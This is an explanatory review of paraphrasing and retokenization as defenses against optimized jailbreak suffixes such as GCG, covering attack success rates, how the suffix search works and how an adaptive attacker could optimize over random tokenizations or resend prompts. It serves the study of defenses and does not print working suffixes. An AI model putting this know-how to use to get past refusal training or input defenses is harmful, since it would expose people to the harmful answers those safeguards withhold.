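# Paraphrasing and retokenization as defenses against jailbreak prompts, and how they fare under adaptive attack

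## What is an optimized jailbreak, and why might rewriting it disarm it?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, as stories, role-plays or appeals to authority. A computer can also search for one, called an optimized jailbreak, and usually finds a string of nonsense that the attacker pastes after the harmful request. Paraphrasing and retokenization are two defenses against such strings. In paraphrasing, a second language model rewords the prompt before the protected model (the target) reads it. Retokenization keeps the wording but changes how the software splits the text into tokens, the units that the model processes. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both defenses against that year's leading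 search attack.

### Tokens and refusals

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single characters, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. "Studying" may be a single token, but it can also be split into "study" and "ing", which gives the model a different input. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and it produces an answer by picking one token after another.

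After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, list the usual methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of sample answers steer the training. A model trained this way refuses a harmful request, typically with an apology and a statement that it cannot help. But the refusal is a learned tendency that comes from the same token probabilities as everything else the model writes. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, observe that such training makes a model safe in the average case, but not against someone actively looking for exceptions.

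### How the search finds a suffix

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a 20-token adversarial suffix. It searches for a suffix that makes the target model likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. A model that begins this way tends to go on to fulfill the request.

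The choice of goal took some thought. If the attacker demanded one exact harmful text, the search would ignore all the other answers that would serve equally well, and the suffix would fit only a single request. Demanding just the word "Sure" has the opposite fault, since a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make that word likely. An opening that repeats the request avoids both problems. Written as a formula, with r for the request, s for the suffix and t for the wanted opening, the program minimizes the loss

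L(s) = −log p(t | r, s),

which falls as the probability of the opening rises.

Tokens are discrete, so the program can't adjust a suffix gradually to lower the loss. It has to swap whole tokens, and there are far too many possible swaps to try them all. GCG narrows them down with the gradient, a set of slopes that estimate how much the loss would change if a different token were placed at each position in the suffix. At every step, the program shortlists the 256 most promising replacements for each of the 20 positions, which makes 5,120 candidate swaps, and draws 512 of them at random. Because the slopes give only rough estimates, the program then runs the model on all 512 altered prompts, measures the true loss of each, and starts the next step from the best one.

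Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix that would work on many requests by adding up the loss over 25 of them, bringing in each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat, the resulting suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. AutoPrompt, an older method that considers swaps at only one preselected position per step, managed 35%. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial ones. When the researchers tried several in turn and counted any success, they reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2.

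The gradient may matter less than testing candidates. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. On Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, random proposals (roughly 33% success) did about as well as gradient-guided ones (roughly 25%).

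Either way, the search takes a lot of computation. In the experiments of Jain and colleagues, the attacker optimizes a 20-token suffix for 500 steps against two 2023 models at once, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, which takes 513,000 model evaluations. (The total is consistent with 513 evaluations per step on each model, one for the gradient and 512 for the candidates.) They estimate that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image-recognition systems, and they argue that computation is the natural limit to place on an attacker. Image research usually limits how much the attacker may alter the picture, so that a person would not notice. Nobody inspects prompts by eye in that way, so a suffix can look as strange as the attacker likes.

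### The case for rewriting

GCG keeps whatever lowers the loss, readable or not, and the effect of the resulting gibberish seems to depend on particular tokens in a particular order. The harmful request before it is in plain language and keeps its meaning when reworded. Both defenses rely on this difference. Changing the tokens while preserving the meaning should destroy the suffix but leave the request intact, and the target model should then refuse the request as it normally would.

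Jain and colleagues hoped that the paraphrasing model would preserve natural instructions but fail to copy the adversarial tokens accurately enough for them to work. They conjectured that the attack exploits specific combinations of tokens, which retokenization would break up by splitting tokens into smaller pieces. They expected retokenization to harm ordinary text less because training data already contains many misspellings and odd fragments.

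These defenses are based on image purification, in which a generative model encodes and reconstructs a picture to remove an attacker's small changes. Such filters often kept the attacker's optimizer from making progress at first, but attackers with full knowledge of the defense overcame them by modifying the optimization.

The hypothesis contains three assumptions, and the experiments in the following sections test each of them.

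One assumption is that the suffix is brittle. The early evidence is mixed. *Mask-GCG*, a 2025 study of which suffix tokens matter, found that about 83% of them have a high impact and that pruning could shorten the suffix by 7.5% without loss of success. Damaging most parts of the string should therefore weaken the attack. On the other hand, Zou and colleagues saw their suffixes transfer to models that represent the same text with completely different tokens, which could not happen if everything depended on the exact token sequence. Hofer and colleagues guarded against possible brittleness by discarding any candidate whose tokens changed when it was converted to ordinary text and back. The assumption does not apply to semantic attacks, which are jailbreaks that work through readable meaning, such as a fictional frame, and have no fragile string to break.

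The defense also assumes that the rewriter will preserve the request's meaning without reproducing the suffix. A paraphraser that drops details spoils ordinary requests, while one that copies its input closely, or that an attacker has learned to steer, may pass the suffix along.

Finally, the target must refuse the plain request, because rewriting only removes the attack and relies on the target's training to produce the refusal. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 harmful requests to six models with no attack attached, up to 15 times each. GPT-4o answered 7% of them at least once, but GPT-3.5 answered 56%. If a rewriter removed every suffix and left the requests intact, GPT-3.5 would still answer about as many.

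### What the attacker knows

In a static attack, the attacker prepares a prompt against the undefended model and then uses it unchanged against the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker accounts for the defense, either by querying the defended system and adjusting the prompt or by optimizing through the defense itself. The distinction is important for paraphrasing because the search that produced the GCG suffixes of 2023 did not include a paraphraser.

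How far an attacker can adapt depends on their access to the system. A white-box attacker knows the weights of every model in the system, including the paraphraser's, and can compute gradients through them. A gray-box attacker knows only some parts, such as the target's weights but not which model paraphrases the prompt or what instruction it follows. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and see the outputs.

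Jain and colleagues treat gray-box robustness as the practical aim and white-box robustness as an aspiration, because commercial developers keep their weights secret and anyone who has a model's weights could remove its refusals by further training, without needing a jailbreak. They also found adaptive attacks on some of their defenses hard to carry out, but attributed this to the weakness of text optimizers in 2023, which they said might change.

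Boreiko and colleagues think those low adaptive success rates created a false sense of security. They tested a filter that blocks prompts containing improbable sequences of tokens. It stopped nearly all static GCG suffixes, as well as static strings from a stronger attack that places the request and a searched suffix inside a fixed template. They then restricted the search to substitutions that pass the filter. The adapted template attack succeeded on 82% of requests on average over ten open-weight models, compared with 89% without the filter. Their filter works differently from a paraphraser, so these figures do not apply to paraphrasing, but they are a good reason to give little weight to a defense tested only against static attacks.

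### Measuring attacks and defenses

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the attack gets the model to answer. Jain and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for the GCG paper. The half relevant here contains 500 harmful instructions on themes such as cybercrime, misinformation and threats. As Luo and Han note, later researchers found duplicate entries in it, so some requests count more than once.

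A judge then has to decide whether a reply counts as an answer. The simplest judge is a keyword list, which scores the attack as a success if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. A rambling or useless reply passes that test too, and *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) points to findings that judging by refusal phrases significantly overestimates success. This is a problem for studies of rewriting, because a garbled prompt can easily produce a reply that neither refuses nor helps. Many newer studies use a language model as judge, which is better but far from exact. Hofer and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5-mini, against what the attacked agent had actually done. It missed no successful attack, but on Qwen3-4B only 52.3% of the attacks it scored as successes were real.

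The number of attempts also changes the result. In Luo and Han's figures for plain harmful requests with no attack, Vicuna answered 58% at least once in five tries, 83% in 15 and 98% in 80. Two success rates are comparable only if the attackers had similar numbers of tries.

A paraphraser that replaced every prompt with a greeting would bring the ASR to zero, but it would also make the model useless. Researchers therefore also measure how well the defended model handles ordinary requests, most often with AlpacaEval. In this test, a judge model compares the defended model's answers to everyday instructions with those of a fixed reference model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the defended model wins. A later version corrects for answer length. If the win rate falls when the defense is switched on, the defense has made the model's answers to ordinary requests worse.

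### Suffix attacks on recent models

Most of the evidence on rewriting comes from 2023 and 2024 models, and suffixes optimized on open models and transferred to commercial systems have since become much less effective. With up to 15 tries per request, Luo and Han got transferred GCG suffixes to succeed on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5, 15% to GPT-4o (2024) and 2% to Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). With the same number of tries, plain requests succeeded in 56%, 7% and 5% of cases, so the suffix didn't help on Claude Sonnet 4. In pilot runs on the most advanced proprietary models, their attacks had success rates close to zero, which they attribute to the providers' extensive internal safety mechanisms. Some other transferred attacks remain more effective. The best one in their comparison reached 44% on Claude Sonnet 4, and prompts that disguise the request inside a structured format did even better, though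 with up to 36 tries.

Hofer and colleagues report a similar drop for prompt injection. They took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other 2025 models. The success rate was between about 22% and 36% on larger Qwen3 models, but it fell to at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The search still works when the attacker has the model's weights. *Claudini* (2026) reports that the best earlier method succeeded on 48% of test requests against an open-weight safety model that OpenAI released in 2025, and that new methods reached 80%. Optimized suffixes therefore remain a threat to services that run on open-weight models, because an attacker can download the same weights and run the search on them.

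## How well does paraphrasing stop suffixes optimized without it?

Paraphrasing stops most GCG suffixes that an attacker optimized against the undefended model. The target then answers about as many harmful requests as it would with no suffix, which is very few for some models and nearly all for others.

### The original experiment

The defense that Jain and colleagues tested first sends each prompt to gpt-3.5-turbo, the 2023 ChatGPT model, with the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences:". The target model receives only the paraphrase. The researchers took this procedure from earlier work on whether text watermarks survive paraphrasing. They capped the paraphrase at 100 tokens, which is plenty for AdvBench's one-sentence requests, and set the temperature to 0.7. Temperature controls how random each token choice is, so at this setting the same prompt can be paraphrased differently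 each time.

One test prompt asked for a plan to hack into a secure network and steal sensitive information, followed by a suffix. Without the defense, the target model began its reply with "Sure, here's a plan", the kind of opening that GCG optimizes suffixes to produce. The paraphraser turned the prompt into "Propose a strategy to breach a highly protected network and illegally obtain confidential data", with no trace of the suffix. Given this version, the target apologized and refused.

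The paraphrase is no less harmful than the original prompt, and it states outright that the act is illegal. The target model refused because of its own training.

The researchers tested the suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, the two models used in the search, and on Alpaca-7B. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) for the plain request, the request with the suffix, and the request with the suffix after paraphrasing.

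| Target model (all from 2023) | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna, no attack that had failed before paraphrasing succeeded after it. The paper's text gives 74 successful attacks before paraphrasing, which conflicts with the 79% in its results. The most likely explanation is that 74 attacks stopped working and five still worked, for a total of 79.

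### The target's own refusals set the limit

With paraphrasing, Vicuna and Guanaco both answered harmful requests at roughly the same rate as when no suffix was attached. The defense looks excellent on Vicuna because that model refuses 95% of these requests when nobody attacks it. Guanaco answers almost a third of them without an attack, and it still did with paraphrasing.

Alpaca is the extreme case. Jain and colleagues trained their copy from LLaMA-7B on mostly harmless instructions, so it learned to follow instructions but hardly ever to refuse them. It answered 95% of requests without a suffix. Adding the suffix raised that rate by only one percentage point, so removing the suffix could barely lower it.

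Paraphrasing therefore can't protect a model that seldom refuses. *SafeAligner* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difference between newer models under other kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4 rated the safety of the replies from 1 to 5. Llama-3-8B averaged 4.37 without any defense and 4.78 with paraphrasing. Qwen1.5-7B was much weaker without a defense, at 1.83, and reached only 3.05 with paraphrasing.

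### When the paraphraser refuses

Alpaca's 88% is seven points below its rate on plain requests. Losing the suffix can't explain that gap, which Jain and colleagues attribute to the paraphraser, ChatGPT. It sometimes recognized that a prompt was harmful and returned an apology instead of a paraphrase, so the target never received the request. An attack on the whole system has to get past the safety training of both models.

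A rough formula shows why this second filter is visible only on Alpaca. Let b be the share of plain requests that the target answers and r the share of prompts that the paraphraser refuses. If the suffix has no effect after rewriting, and the two models refuse independently of each other, then

ASR ≈ (1 − r) × b.

For Alpaca, 88% = (1 − r) × 95%, so r is about 7%. The same 7% would lower Vicuna's rate from 5% to about 4.7%, too small a change to notice in a test of this kind. The two models probably tend to refuse the same requests, so the paraphraser would add even less protection to a well-trained target.

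If the paraphraser is less well aligned than the target, the second filter largely disappears. The paraphraser rewrites whatever it receives, so the defense depends on the rewrite removing the suffix and on the target's own training. That may be enough for a target that refuses reliably. For Alpaca, the formula with r = 0 gives an ASR of 95%, so paraphrasing provides practically no protection.

*NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) deliberately sets up this situation in its version of the defense, which tells GPT-4 to rewrite the input "even if harmful" and not to refuse. This suits an experiment on whether an attack survives rewriting, because refusals by the paraphraser would obscure the result. A company that deploys the defense would have good reason to keep the refusals, but some of its protection would then come from having a second safety-trained model read the prompt, which doesn't require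 paraphrasing.

The company also can't count on those refusals, because the paraphraser reads the suffix too. Zou and colleagues' suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5, so a suffix might make the paraphraser less likely to refuse, even if it doesn't appear in the paraphrase.

### Do the results hold with other judges?

Jain and colleagues scored replies with a keyword list, which could have made the defense look better than it was. A reply that contains "illegal" anywhere counts as a refusal. In the network example, the paraphraser added "illegally" to the request. If a target model complied with such a paraphrase and repeated the request in its first line, its harmful answer would count as a refusal.

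The opposite error is also possible. When the paraphraser apologizes, the target may receive the apology as its prompt. The target's polite reply might contain none of the listed phrases and so count as a successful attack.

Two studies from 2024 avoid this problem by using language models as judges, and they still found large drops in ASR. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, ran GCG separately on each of 50 AdvBench requests for 200 steps. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 lowered the ASR from 92% to 16% on Vicuna-13B and from 34% to 2% on Llama-2-13B. They also attacked GPT-3.5 itself with suffixes found on open models. Three of the 50 requests succeeded without the defense and none with it.

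*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) also used 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-3.5 as both paraphraser and judge. Paraphrasing reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 20% on Vicuna-13B and from 92% to 10% on Llama-2-7B.

The samples are so small that each request changes the measured rate by two percentage points, and a measured 16% is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 29%. The two results for Vicuna-13B are therefore not statistically different.

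The starting rates vary much more, from 34% on one Llama-2 model to 92% on another. The studies differ in model size, search settings and judge, any of which could explain the gap. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports only 3% for GCG on Llama-2, which it attributes mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. ASRs are therefore hard to compare across studies. The drop within a single study is more informative, and it is large in both the 34% and the 92% study.

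Neither study reports results for plain requests alongside its paraphrasing results, so it is unclear how many of the remaining successes on Vicuna-13B came from attacks that still worked after paraphrasing and how many from requests Vicuna would have answered anyway. The difference between targets does fit the earlier pattern, though. Wang and colleagues note that Vicuna's developers built it on Llama-2 without particular attention to safety. In both studies, Vicuna remained easier to jailbreak after paraphrasing than Meta's safety-trained version of Llama-2.

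All these attacks are static. Wang and colleagues ran GCG only on undefended targets because the probability it maximizes isn't readily available for a system made of several models in a row. Their results therefore only show what happens when an attacker ignores the paraphraser. An attacker may not have to ignore it, since Jain and colleagues themselves found a way to attack a paraphraser whose weights are known.

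### What happens to the suffix

Jain and colleagues report that ChatGPT ignored the suffix in most cases. Ji and colleagues looked more closely, with a different paraphraser, and found something else. They had Vicuna-13B paraphrase 100 prompts with GCG suffixes and sorted the results by hand. The suffix had disappeared in only 17 of them. In the other 83, Vicuna had turned the nonsense into a readable instruction:

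- 25 asked for a particular output format, such as a poem in the style of Milton.
- 23 asked for the answer in the form of code.
- 17 asked for a certain tone.
- 10 set up a role or scenario.
- 8 asked for another language.

These instructions might have come from Vicuna's paraphrasing rather than the gibberish itself, so the researchers tested whether they matched the original attack's effect on the target. They took two attacks that combined the same harmful request with different suffixes, and showed people paraphrases of both along with the target's reply to one of the originals. People picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In one case, the paraphrase asked for a humorous, mathematical guide to identity theft, and the target's reply to the original attack had offered one.

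An example from Wang and colleagues suggests that this can also happen with GPT-3.5. The request was for a plan to steal from a charity, and the suffix happened to include the word "website". The undefended target explained how to steal from a charity's website. The paraphrase also mentioned a website, but the target refused it.

Paraphrasing removes the suffix's exact tokens, but some of their meaning can survive in plain words, usually in a form too weak to stop the target from refusing. That meaning may also help explain why GCG suffixes transfer to models with different tokenizers. It points to a weakness in the defense, because a paraphraser is meant to preserve meaning, including any it detects in the attack. Jailbreaks written in ordinary language benefit from this far more than GCG suffixes do.

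SmoothLLM, a cruder defense from 2023, did at least as well against these suffixes. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the replies. In Wang and colleagues' test on Vicuna-13B, it held static GCG to an 8% success rate, against 16% for paraphrasing. Ji and colleagues tried three kinds of character change on the same model and measured between 0% and 14%, against 20% for paraphrasing. Random changes may have an advantage because they don't translate the suffix into anything. The majority vote probably helps too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random changes.

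### Newer attacks and newer targets

Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, tested paraphrasing on Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, with 100 AdvBench requests. Their paraphraser was gpt-4o-mini, and they counted a failed or empty rewrite as a refusal. Four existing attacks all lost most or much of their success:

| Attack | No defense | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 12% |
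| I-GCG, a refinement of GCG | 15% | 5% |
| AdvPrefix, which aims for openings chosen to suit the target | 25% | 11% |
| COLD-Attack, which also favors fluent text | 35% | 4% |

All four attacks rely on gradients, so none of them could have optimized through the paraphraser, gpt-4o-mini, whose weights OpenAI has not released. In that respect they resemble the static attacks in the earlier studies.

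COLD-Attack had the lowest success rate of the four attacks after paraphrasing. This is surprising because its suffixes are fluent, and a paraphraser should be able to restate their meaning better than that of gibberish. Apparently, a fluent suffix can still depend on its exact wording. Fluency did help against a filter that blocks improbable text, where COLD-Attack still succeeded on 26% of requests and the other three attacks on none.

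The attack that Xiu and colleagues propose did much better, succeeding on 98% of requests despite the paraphraser. Its suffixes for Llama-3 average only about three tokens. The researchers think the suffixes survive because they are short, coherent phrases that keep their meaning when reworded. The success rate may be overstated, because the scorer judges success by the same five qualities that the attack uses to choose its goals. Even so, the result suggests that not every optimized suffix is as fragile as GCG's.

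Published tests of paraphrasing against static suffixes seem to include no target model released after 2024. Xiu and colleagues attacked 40 open-weight models, including 2025 releases such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3 series, but they tested the defenses only on Llama-3. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) tests retokenization on Qwen3 models, but not paraphrasing.

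The missing tests may not matter much for the best-protected commercial models. On Claude Sonnet 4, Luo and Han's transferred GCG suffixes did no better than plain requests, so a paraphraser would have no added effect to remove. The tests matter more for open-weight models, because GCG-style searches still succeed on them. Anyone who plans to put a paraphraser in front of such a model can start by measuring what share of harmful requests the model answers without an attack. The ASR is unlikely to fall far below that rate unless the paraphraser itself refuses many prompts.

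## How does retokenization work, and how much does it help?

Retokenization is much weaker than paraphrasing against GCG suffixes. When Jain and colleagues tested it, suffix attacks still succeeded on about half of the requests to Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, compared with 5% and 33%, respectively, under paraphrasing. This is surprising because retokenization almost always destroys the exact token sequence that the GCG search found.

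### How a tokenizer builds a word

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* so that translation models could spell unfamiliar words from smaller known pieces. A program splits a large body of text into characters, then repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighboring pieces into a new piece. This produces a vocabulary of pieces and a ranked list of merge rules.

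Their toy example learns four rules from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider":

1. Join "r" to an invisible marker for the end of a word.
2. Join "l" and "o" into "lo".
3. Join "lo" and "w" into "low".
4. Join "e" and the word-final "r" into "er".

The word "lower" is not in the list, but these rules can still build it. The tokenizer starts from single letters and keeps applying the highest-ranked rule that fits. Rule 1 only attaches the marker, and the other three do the visible work:

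l · o · w · e · r → lo · w · e · r → low · e · r → low · er

No rule joins "low" and "er", so "lower" becomes two tokens. A real tokenizer has many thousands of rules, and common words usually end up as a single token. In this scheme, merges never cross word boundaries. The procedure always splits the same text in the same way, and the result is called the canonical tokenization.

### Skipping merges at random

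*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) made the procedure random. At every step, the algorithm lists all the merges that currently fit, deletes each one with probability p, and carries out the highest-ranked merge that remains. It then makes a new list from the resulting pieces and repeats until the list is empty, either because no merge fits or because it has deleted every one that did. With p = 0 this is ordinary BPE, and with p = 1 every word stays split into single characters.

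Two random runs on "lower" might give:

- low · e · r, if the algorithm deletes the last merge, which would have formed "er".
- lo · w · er, if it deletes the merge that forms "low", carries out the one that forms "er", and then deletes the first merge again when it comes up a second time.

Retokenization changes how a word is split but still uses tokens from the model's normal vocabulary, so the model can process the word, though it has rarely seen it split that way.

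Provilkov and colleagues designed BPE-dropout for training translation models, so that the models would see several splits of each word. They usually set p = 0.1 and turned dropout off when the trained model was in use. Jain and colleagues instead applied dropout to the prompts of models trained on normally tokenized text. Such a mismatch between training and use can be harmful. For example, the translation models trained with high values of p could not translate normally tokenized text. A defender therefore can't keep raising p to break up suffixes more thoroughly.

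### The chance that a suffix survives intact

Suppose that each of a suffix's 20 tokens is a separate word of at least two characters, and that p = 0.4. Just before such a word is complete, it consists of two pieces, and only one merge can join them. The algorithm keeps that merge with probability 0.6. If it deletes the merge, the list is empty and the word stays broken. Skipping earlier merges can only make it less likely that the word gets this far. Each token therefore survives with a probability of at most 0.6, and since the words don't affect each other,

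P(all 20 tokens survive) ≤ 0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 27,000.

Real GCG suffixes are messier, with single punctuation marks and word fragments that run together. A single character needs few merges or none, so it is more likely to survive. Fragments within one word also survive more often than the calculation assumes, because a deleted merge can be tried again if another merge in the same word goes ahead. Under the published algorithm with p = 0.4, "low" and "er" both survive in "lower" about 33% of the time, compared with 13% if the same four merges took place in two separate words.

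Counting words instead of tokens gives a more cautious bound, because the last merge needed in a word is never retried. If the 20 tokens formed only ten words, each needing at least one merge, the exact sequence would still reach the target model at most 0.6% of the time.

### Results with the suffix present

Jain and colleagues tried dropout rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and averaged four runs because the splits are random. They tested Vicuna and Guanaco, the two models used in the suffix search, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, which has a different vocabulary. A rate of 0.4 protected Vicuna and Guanaco best. In one example at 0.8, Vicuna no longer seemed to understand the prompt and asked for clarification.

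The table shows the ASR with canonical tokens and with 40% dropout. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the ASR was with the suffix than on plain requests under the same tokenization.

| Target model (all from 2023) | ASR, canonical | ASR, p = 0.4 | Added by suffix, canonical | Added by suffix, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 73 | 41 |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 64 | 19 |
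| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 78% | −8 | 5 |

Falcon's result reveals little about the defense because there was no working attack for retokenization to break. The model already answered 78% of plain requests, and adding a suffix found on the other two models made it slightly less compliant.

On Guanaco, retokenization removed most of the suffix's effect, but on Vicuna more than half remained. Dropout also raised the final attack success rate by making both models answer plain harmful requests somewhat more often. That increase is only five points on Vicuna, so the suffix must still account for most of Vicuna's 52% attack success rate.

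An average attack success rate of 52% over random splits could mean that retokenization reliably stops the attack on about half of the requests and never on the others, or that each request succeeds under about half of the splits. In the second case, an attacker could resend the request to get a new split, and at least one of five independent tries would succeed about 97% of the time. The published averages don't show which is closer to the truth, but a defense that draws a new split for every message should be tested with repeated attempts.

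### What still carries the attack?

The results on Vicuna show that this suffix could work without its exact token sequence. Other suffixes seem far more fragile. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a strengthened version of GCG to attack Llama-3-8B, which was protected by a filter for improbable text. When the tokens in the search matched those the model later received, the attack succeeded on 88% of 50 requests, averaged over three runs. Without a check that they matched, it succeeded on 9.3%. An extra space between the request and the suffix can cause a mismatch.

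The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. Jain and colleagues' suffix had to work on two models at once, which may have favored strings that depend less on exact tokens. Vicuna may also refuse less firmly than Llama-3, so a damaged suffix can still jailbreak it. In the Llama-3 test, the filter may have blocked some of the strings whose tokens had changed.

The attack's remaining success on Vicuna has several plausible explanations, none of which the experiment tested directly. Enough of the suffix may survive retokenization for the attack to still work. In the calculation above, up to 12 of the 20 tokens stay whole on average, and the others are split but keep their spelling. *Mask-GCG* found that most suffix tokens matter, which would explain why the attack weakens, but it removed tokens entirely instead of splitting them.

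Familiarity with odd word fragments should help the target model read ordinary text after retokenization, but it could also help the model read a split suffix. If part of a suffix's effect comes from its readable meaning, as Ji and colleagues' paraphrases suggest, splitting its tokens would leave that part largely intact.

Dropout also splits the harmful request, which may make the target model less likely to refuse it. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) reports that breaking up words with inserted spaces weakens the refusal signal in five families of models. A small weakening might have little effect on a plain request but be enough to make the model comply when a damaged suffix is also present.

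### An attack made of single characters

Jain and colleagues also tried to evade the defense with an attack that restricted the suffix to individual characters separated by spaces, which leaves BPE-dropout little to split.

| Target model | Spaced characters, canonical | Spaced characters, p = 0.4 | Original suffix, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 11% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 77% | 50% | 52% |
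| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 87% | 81% | 78% |

With dropout, the new suffix did no better than the original on Vicuna and Guanaco, and only slightly better on Falcon. On Vicuna, the new suffix failed even without the defense. Its success rate was 7%, one percentage point above the rate for plain requests, because the 2023 search never found a spaced string that worked on this model. The Vicuna result therefore shows a limit of that search and isn't evidence that retokenization works.

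The drop on Guanaco from 77% to 50% may have come mostly from changes to the tokens of the request, since dropout could do little to the spaced characters in the suffix. GCG optimizes a suffix for the text that comes before it, so a suffix tuned to one tokenization of the request may work less well with another. But tokenizers often attach a space to the character that follows it, so dropout may also have disturbed the suffix a little.

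The researchers optimized the spaced suffix without dropout. The search could therefore have produced a string that worked under one tokenization but failed under most others, so the attack's weak results are poor evidence that retokenization withstands an attacker who plans for it.

### Optimizing over random splits

Computer vision has a standard answer to random defenses, called expectation over transformation. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) describes the method and adapts it to text. Instead of optimizing against one version of the input, the attacker optimizes the average result over many random versions. For retokenization, with r for the request, s for the suffix, t for the wanted opening and τ for a random split, the loss would be

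L(s) = E_τ[−log p(t | τ(r, s))],

where E_τ is the average over splits. A suffix with a low average loss has to work under many tokenizations.

The attacker can estimate this average by testing each candidate under, say, ten random splits. In Jain and colleagues' setting, that would increase the number of model evaluations about tenfold, from 513,000 to more than five million. Using fewer splits saves computation but makes the estimate noisier, so a poor candidate may look good by chance.

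GCG's gradients are hard to use with this method because each split can have a different number of tokens. But the attacker may not need them. Chen and colleagues dropped gradients from their attack on Llama-3-8B and tested candidate swaps directly. Putting the gradients back lowered the attack success rate from 88% to 42.7%, although the three runs ranged from 4% to 82%.

No published attack seems to have been optimized under BPE-dropout. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' tests of other random defenses, which mask or replace tokens or characters. Llama-3-8B still refused 64% to 82% of the attacked requests with these defenses, but none with the non-random defenses in the same comparison.

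Chen and colleagues don't accept the higher figures as proof of robustness. They argue that a 20-token suffix is long enough to change how a safety detector classifies a request, and that randomness probably keeps the search from finding successful suffixes that do exist. A failed search only shows that one attack failed, so they also calculated how many token changes a defense can provably withstand. When GPT-4o was used to detect harmful prompts with random token replacement, the guarantee covered an average of about two changed tokens anywhere in the prompt, far fewer than a GCG suffix adds.

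### Retokenization in later studies

Later researchers have mostly used retokenization as a baseline, often in a milder form. *SafeDecoding* (2024) set the dropout rate p to 0.2 and cited Jain and colleagues, whose best rate was 0.4, for the choice. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) also used 0.2 in their paper on ArtPrompt, an attack that hides a sensitive word by drawing its letters with symbols. Using half the best rate may make the defense look weaker than it is.

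ArtPrompt has no optimized suffix for retokenization to break. When it could use several drawing styles, it succeeded on an average of 52% of 50 AdvBench requests across five models, both with and without the defense. But the ASR changed considerably on individual models, falling from 78% to 54% on GPT-3.5 and from 52% to 30% on Claude 2, and rising from 32% to 56% on GPT-4 and from 76% to 86% on Gemini Pro. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the spaces added by retokenization created a new lettering style that was even less likely to trigger a refusal. Because the spaces altered the text the target received, this was not quite the defense that Jain and colleagues tested, which leaves the text unchanged.

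Retokenization appears effective in the broadest test. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* applied it to 59 small models, including some from the Llama-3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, and used a trained classifier as judge. Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 60% of 70 harmful questions for Llama-3.2-3B and 70% for Qwen3-4B. Retokenization lowered the average attack success rate across all 59 models to nearly 20% for most of the 11 attacks, and worked particularly well against GCG. Some weaker families still had rates between 20% and 60%.

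But these models answered plain harmful questions about 39% of the time on average, based on the study's figures for each model. If retokenization had only broken the attack, the ASR should have fallen to roughly that level, not to 20%. The study's examples suggest why it fell further. After retokenization, MobiLlama-1B interpreted "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. The attack failed because the model misinterpreted the question, and retokenization can cause the same problem with ordinary users' questions.

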